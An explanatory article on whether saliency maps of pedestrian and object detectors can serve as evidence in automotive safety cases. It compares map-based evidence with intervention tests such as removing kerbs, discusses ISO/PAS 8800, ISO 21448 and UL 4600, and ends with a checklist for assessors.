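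Another of their experiments serves as a rough control because it also required cutting and pasting. They moved objects within the same photograph and filled the holes left behind. Misses of the moved objects rose by an average of 16 per cent, compared with 90 to 227 per cent for objects on new backgrounds. The two experiments used different photographs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that cutting and pasting caused only a small part of the rise in misses on new backgrounds.

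Someone should still look at the edited images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) edited photographs of seals and had experts judge whether the results were ecologically plausible. For the kerb test, the reviewers should reject bad edits before seeing the detector's output, and discard the control copy along with the kerb copy. An engineer can also have the tool repaint a kerb to look as it did before. If detections then disappear, the tool's editing caused the loss.

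### Cues that an edit cannot isolate

Some cues, such as fog, low sun and the height of the camera, have no region to repaint. Large objects are also difficult to remove. Shetty and colleagues found that their removal tool worked poorly on them because it had to generate most of the picture. In such cases, staged recordings are better evidence. The same person can walk the same route with and without a temporary kerb, or at two times of day, although changing the time of day also changes everything else that depends on the light.

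A near-zero change after removing the kerb doesn't always rule out reliance on it, because the detector may be using a redundant cue, such as a shadow, in its place. The engineer should therefore also remove the kerb and the shadow together.

The procedure also tests only cues that someone has thought of. To look for others, the engineer can paste the same 500 pedestrians into images of new streets. As a control, the engineer can cut them out and paste them back where they were. If the detector misses 50 more pedestrians on the new streets than in the control, and the kerb accounts for only 21 of those, most of the loss has another cause. It could be an unknown cue or a poor match between the pedestrians and their new backgrounds.

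### When to test without a map

An engineer who already suspects a particular cue should test it directly, without making saliency maps first. Testing 500 photographs in three versions takes 1,500 detector runs, while making D-RISE maps for the same photographs with 5,000 masks each takes 2.5 million. Editing the photographs takes time, but the engineer would have to do it after making the maps anyway. Direct testing is also better when the detector misses a pedestrian because a cue is absent, or when the suspected cue is a property of the whole image.

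An object's position is one such property. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that accept text prompts by generating unusual objects in street photographs. Mütze and colleagues made 20 versions of each of 179 photographs and removed failed edits by hand, which left 3,539 images. The detectors' misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was. They missed no objects in most scenes but almost all of them in some. Counting the misses in each scene revealed this pattern, which a map of one detection could not have shown because the object appears in only one place.

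Saliency maps are more useful when nobody suspects a particular shortcut yet. If a detector reports a pedestrian on an empty pavement, a map can narrow the search from the whole street to a bollard or a patch of shadow, which the engineer can then remove from the image.

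## Deciding what a map is worth in a safety case

Suppose a supplier submits saliency maps for 300 pedestrian detections. None of the maps has a bright area outside the pedestrian, and the supplier concludes that the detector uses no shortcuts. An assessor has to decide how much these maps strengthen the case that the detector is safe.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) defines a safety case as applying only to "a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers often draw its argument as a tree. A broad claim at the top, such as "pedestrian detection is acceptably safe", rests on narrower claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. The value of a saliency map used as evidence therefore depends on the claim directly above it.

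Evidence needs four properties to support such a claim:

- It addresses a claim that could turn out to be false. "The detector looks at pedestrians" is too vague, but "removing kerbs raises the share of missed pedestrians by no more than 1 percentage point" has a pass mark.
- It has a known error rate, so the assessor can tell how often it would look just as good if the claim were false.
- It covers the conditions in which the car will drive.
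- Another team can repeat it with the same detector, images and settings and get the same result.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a safety argument for a road-sign detector that has most of these properties, without mentioning any explanation method. The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres and reach a mean average precision of 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness. People outside the development team assemble the verification images. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen model still reaches 0.90 at a haze level of 0.5.

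A detector with a shortcut could still meet the 95 per cent requirement. If it missed a sign in each frame independently 5 per cent of the time, it would miss the sign in ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But if it misses only the signs that lack a certain cue, and one sign in twenty lacks it, the detector still succeeds in 95 per cent of frames but misses one sign in twenty in all ten frames. Looking for shortcuts is worthwhile because it can uncover such shared causes of misses across frames.

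The images in Hawkins's example could contain a shortcut. They come from German roads, although the car is meant for British ones. The team removes images of signs that Britain does not use, but none of the checks Hawkins describes covers which side of the road the signs are on. German signs usually stand on the right and British ones on the left, so the detector could learn to expect signs on the right. An average saliency map might provide weak evidence of this, and moving the signs in the images would test it.

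### What the standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a broken part or software bug, such as when a detector runs as designed but misses a pedestrian. According to *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), the standard provides only a high-level method and leaves how to construct evidence open to interpretation. A supplier who uses maps as evidence therefore has to justify them.

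ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in production road vehicles. It describes properties that can support a safety claim but, according to ISO, does not cover the details of specific AI methods. Priyadershi et al. (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, report that its Annex D includes explainability among these properties. They analysed four safety publications, including ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, and found that such standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods. A supplier can therefore offer saliency maps as evidence of explainability, but the annex entry does not make any particular map sufficient evidence.

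Hawkins lists two requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 that bear more directly on shortcuts. Verification must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", and reliance on kerbs would be such a property. Every test case also needs pass/fail criteria, so inspecting a heatmap without first deciding what would count as a failure does not meet the second requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800 also uses a chain of causes and effects to trace faults to their roots. UL Solutions gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain animal, which the detector then misses on the road. In the kerb example, the root cause is the training data, and a person on a road without kerbs triggers the failure. A map can help an engineer find the link between them, which is the detector's reliance on kerbs. Priyadershi et al. interpret the demand for causal evidence as a demand for interventions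 rather than associations, although the standard does not word it that way. Under their interpretation, a test that removes the kerb would be better evidence than a map that highlights it.

UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products. Underwriters Laboratories says it sets criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't mandate how to produce most of the contents. UL Standards & Engagement adds that it "does not define performance or pass/fail criteria for safety". The supplier therefore has to choose and defend a pass mark for the maps.

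An outside assessor may not examine that choice closely. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes an assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess the technical substance. A misleading map could pass such an audit if the supplier had filed it correctly.

### Four claims a map might support

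Maps are most useful for finding faults during development. For example, the map of a false seal detection led Zhou and colleagues to suspect black ice. If the map is wrong, the engineer loses a few hours, and nobody has relied on it to declare the detector safe. The engineer needs little extra evidence, only a second map made with new random masks and an edited image that confirms the cause.

A map can also help a team decide what to test next. Errors in a map do more harm here, because a team with limited time may never test the regions that are dark on the map. The supplier should show that maps find more faults than a simpler way of choosing tests. The team could edit 100 regions that are bright on the maps and 100 random regions at similar distances from the pedestrians. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 12 of the first set and 3 of the second, the maps are helping the team find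 faults. Keeping some random tests also gives the team a chance to find cues that the maps don't show.

A saliency map is weaker evidence when a supplier claims to have removed a known shortcut. Suppose the team retrains the detector on images of pedestrians on roads without kerbs, and the maps no longer highlight kerbs. This is consistent with the claim, but training can change a map without changing what the detector relies on. The main evidence has to come from repeating the kerb intervention on new photographs, with a limit set beforehand.

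For example, the retrained detector might miss 6 of 500 pedestrians only after the kerb change and 4 only after the control change. The kerb's effect is then 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of −0.8 to 1.6, compared with 4.2 points before retraining. This result would meet a limit of 2 points but not 1 point. The team should also check whether the detector has switched to another cue, such as the pedestrian's shadow, and can use new maps to decide where to look.

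Maps give the least support to a claim that no shortcut exists, because that claim covers every possible cue in every condition of use, including cues nobody has thought of. To support it, the supplier would need a measured hit rate for each kind of cue, a random sample from each condition, and tests of changes that affect the whole scene. Even then, the result would only put an upper limit on how common shortcuts are; it would not prove that there are none.

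### Why clean maps prove little

The supplier's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, which is that the maps would have revealed a shortcut if the detector had one. Suppose this is always true, and that a fraction q of all detections depend on a shortcut. The chance that 300 randomly chosen maps all look clean is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099, so the supplier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

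If reviewers recognise a shortcut in only a fraction h of the affected maps, the chance becomes (1 − hq)³⁰⁰, and the limit rises to 0.0099 ÷ h.

| Affected maps that reviewers recognise | Upper limit after 300 clean maps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No limit |

An average hit rate can make the result look better than it is. If the hit rate is 90 per cent for a painted mark and 10 per cent for a slight blur, the average gives a limit of 2.0 per cent, but the limit for shortcuts based on blur is 9.9 per cent.

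The formula also needs a hit rate per map. A planted-shortcut study may instead report how often reviewers caught a biased detector after seeing many of its maps, which is easier if the same pattern keeps appearing. To get the rate per map, the team can remove the planted cue from each image to find which detections depend on it, then mix the maps of those detections with others and count how many of the cue-dependent ones reviewers recognise.

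If the supplier samples only successful detections, the sample leaves out the most important failures. For example, if a detector relies on kerbs and misses a person on a country road, that person won't be in the sample. The supplier should sample from all labelled pedestrians, including those the detector missed, although a map still can't highlight a kerb that isn't in the image.

The limit of 1 per cent applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. If 270 of the 300 maps come from driving by day and 30 from driving at night, the limit for night alone is 9.5 per cent, even if the maps are perfect. If none come from roads without kerbs, the sample gives no limit for those roads.

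Covering every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Hawkins's example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. If all of them could occur, 300 maps for each would mean 518,400 maps, or 420 days of computing at D-RISE's 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3. A supplier would have to group the combinations and explain why a result for one applies to the others in its group.

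Images from the same drive also provide less evidence than independent ones. If 300 frames come from ten drives, and all the frames in a drive either involve the shortcut or don't, the sample contains only ten independent observations and the limit is 26 per cent.

Finding one confirmed shortcut among 300 independent maps raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent, assuming perfect maps. After fixing that fault, the supplier needs to check a new sample to return to the lower figure, because it has now used the original 300 images to improve the detector.

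### A safety argument built on internal features

Feifel's dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (defended in December 2025) builds a safety argument for a pedestrian detector without saliency maps. Feifel considers these maps limited and excludes methods that explain a network only after training. Instead, Feifel designs the detector so that its internal features form clusters for the head, torso, arms and legs.

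One branch of the argument concerns clearly visible pedestrians near the car and uses miss rates as evidence. Other branches concern the body-part clusters and the detector's ability to apply what it learned from synthetic images to real ones. Feifel leaves robustness, uncertainty and some kinds of detection error as open issues.

"Near the car" means within 24 metres at 30 km/h or 48 metres at 50 km/h, which Feifel gives as the braking distances. The published formula and parameters give 22 and 45 metres. The difference is small and errs towards including more pedestrians, but an assessor should be able to trace such figures.

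To measure the clusters, Feifel compares two distances from the centre of each body-part cluster. The distance a is close to the largest for features of that body part, and b is close to the smallest for background features:

cluster quality = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A value near 1 means the body part and the background are well separated. On synthetic street images, Feifel's detector averaged 0.91, and a similar detector without the special design averaged −0.19. With median distances instead of near-extreme ones, the values were closer, at 0.85 and 0.52.

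A detector can rely on a shortcut even when its feature clusters are well separated. A "leg" feature can draw on pixels beyond the leg, so the detector could use the kerb to recognise legs and still keep leg features far from background features. Checking this would require the same kerb intervention as for any other detector.

Cluster quality also poorly predicts how many pedestrians a detector misses. The table shows Feifel's results on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The miss rate covers clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres and is averaged over several confidence settings.

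| Detector | Cluster quality | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Body-part design, trained on synthetic images | 0.82 | 17.4% |
| The same design, adapted with unlabelled real images | 0.87 | 8.3% |
| Ordinary design, trained on labelled real images | Not reported | 3.0% |

Adaptation halved the miss rate but raised cluster quality only slightly. The ordinary detector missed the fewest pedestrians, though it had the advantage of real labels. Feifel argues that measuring the clusters is still valuable because the detector's design predicts them, so the measurement tests an assumption stated in advance. That is better than picking a persuasive heatmap afterwards, but the safety case still needs the miss rates.

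Feifel also writes that existing safety standards do not require interpretability. However, the dissertation treats ISO/PAS 8800 as a draft, so this may not be true of the published version.

### Maps of a worker beside a robot

Andres and colleagues come closer to using saliency maps in safety practice. One of their detectors finds people who share a workspace with a robot arm, where a missed person could be injured. In one example, the D-RISE map highlighted a worker's head. A safety engineer would want to know whether the detector still finds someone whose head is hidden behind the arm. Andres and colleagues scored the maps for localisation and faithfulness, which does not test this.

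Even if perfect maps of all 18 test images had shown no shortcut, the upper limit on the rate of shortcut reliance would be about 15 per cent. The true uncertainty would be greater, because the images came from only three cameras, and images from the same camera share a background.

The results also show why a supplier should repeat the analysis after changing the detector. When Andres and colleagues retrained the detector on images of half the width and height, D-RISE's deletion score rose from 0.044 to 0.170 (lower is better). At a quarter of the original dimensions, it was 0.076. Across four sizes of YOLOv8, the score ranged from 0.044 to 0.229 without a clear pattern. Some of this variation may be chance, given so few images, but good maps of one version of a detector are weak evidence about the next version.

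When Andres and colleagues used a small sliding window instead of random masks, up to 98 per cent of a map's energy lay inside the object's box. However, this method produced usable maps only for the robot's gripper, not for people, and the average excluded the failures. The paper states this under its table, but a reader who saw only the 98 per cent in a safety case could think it applied to the workers.

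These maps could help engineers find faults or choose tests. They would not support a claim that the detector is free of shortcuts, and Andres and colleagues do not make that claim.

### Supporting evidence or false assurance

Some researchers count explanations as one kind of evidence among several. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses them in a safety argument for a system that advises doctors on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. It concludes that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists explanations of a model's behaviour as a separate category of evidence, alongside tests, formal analysis and data from use.

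An older argument for explanations is based on traceability. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, describes the links from safety requirements to code and test cases as the backbone of a safety case. A neural network has no line of code for "detect pedestrians without relying on kerbs", so explanations might supply part of the missing link. A saliency map supplies only a small part, because it connects one detection to regions of one image but doesn't connect the requirement to the network's weights.

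How much a pass adds depends on the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates. With the earlier example's hit rate of 70 per cent and false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, a clean detector is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3 times as likely to pass as a biased one, so a pass is weak evidence that the detector is clean. If the reviewers flagged both kinds equally often, a pass would add nothing.

Combining maps with other evidence helps only if the two do not share a weakness. Suppose the accuracy test and the maps both use photographs of city streets. Both can look good for a detector that fails on country roads, so an assessor who counts them as independent evidence will be too confident.

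The opposing view is that maps create false assurance, because a clear picture persuades people to stop testing. The experiments described earlier give this view mixed support. The maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study made uninformed participants trust the biased model less, but in Zhao and Chan's study, confidence rose much more than accuracy. Neither experiment measured whether assessors who see maps ask for fewer tests, which is the harm that matters most here.

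Another objection is that maps are the wrong type of evidence for a causal claim. If Priyadershi et al.'s interpretation is right, an attention map that only shows where a detector gathered information would not be enough. The objection is weaker for D-RISE, which intervenes on the image, though not by removing only the kerb.

Saliency maps are useful supporting evidence when an engineer uses them to find a fault or choose a test, because a later experiment can correct a mistake. They risk giving false assurance when a supplier uses maps that show no shortcut to claim that none exists, because nothing in the process then checks the maps. An assessor can separate these uses by removing the maps from the safety case and seeing which claims lose their support. Those claims need either a measured hit rate for the maps or direct evidence from an intervention.

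### A checklist for an assessor

1. **Claim.** Find the exact claim that the maps support, its pass mark and the date on which the supplier set it. If the supplier chose the pass mark after seeing the maps, ask for a new sample.
2. **Method and settings.** Check the detector version, image size, explained output, and layer or masks, along with the fill colour, random seed and treatment of negative values. Choose ten detections and have someone outside the supplier's team remake their maps. If the new maps differ by more than the method's normal noise, reject the set until the supplier explains why.
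3. **Sampling rule.** Ask who chose the images, how, and from which drives. The sample should include missed pedestrians, and the report should give the number of maps for each condition and the number of failed maps. Treat hand-picked maps as illustrations.
4. **Randomisation result.** Look for a comparison with a fully randomised detector, scored separately for the object and its surroundings. If the surroundings stay bright in the same places, the maps cannot support a claim about context.
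5. **Planted-shortcut hit rate.** Ask for the hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of cue, the number of detectors tested, and the results of reviewers who saw no maps. Recalculate the sampling limit with the lowest plausible hit rate per map. Without a hit rate, clean maps give no numerical limit.
6. **Disagreement.** Check whether a second method with different weaknesses highlighted other regions, and what the supplier did about them. An averaged map is not an answer. Each unresolved region should remain on the list of suspected shortcuts.
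7. **Interventions.** For every suspected shortcut, look for the number of pedestrians missed after the change and after a control change, with a range of uncertainty and a limit set beforehand. The tests should also cover some regions that were dark on the maps. If the top of the range exceeds the limit, the supplier has not shown that the shortcut is gone, however clean the new maps look.
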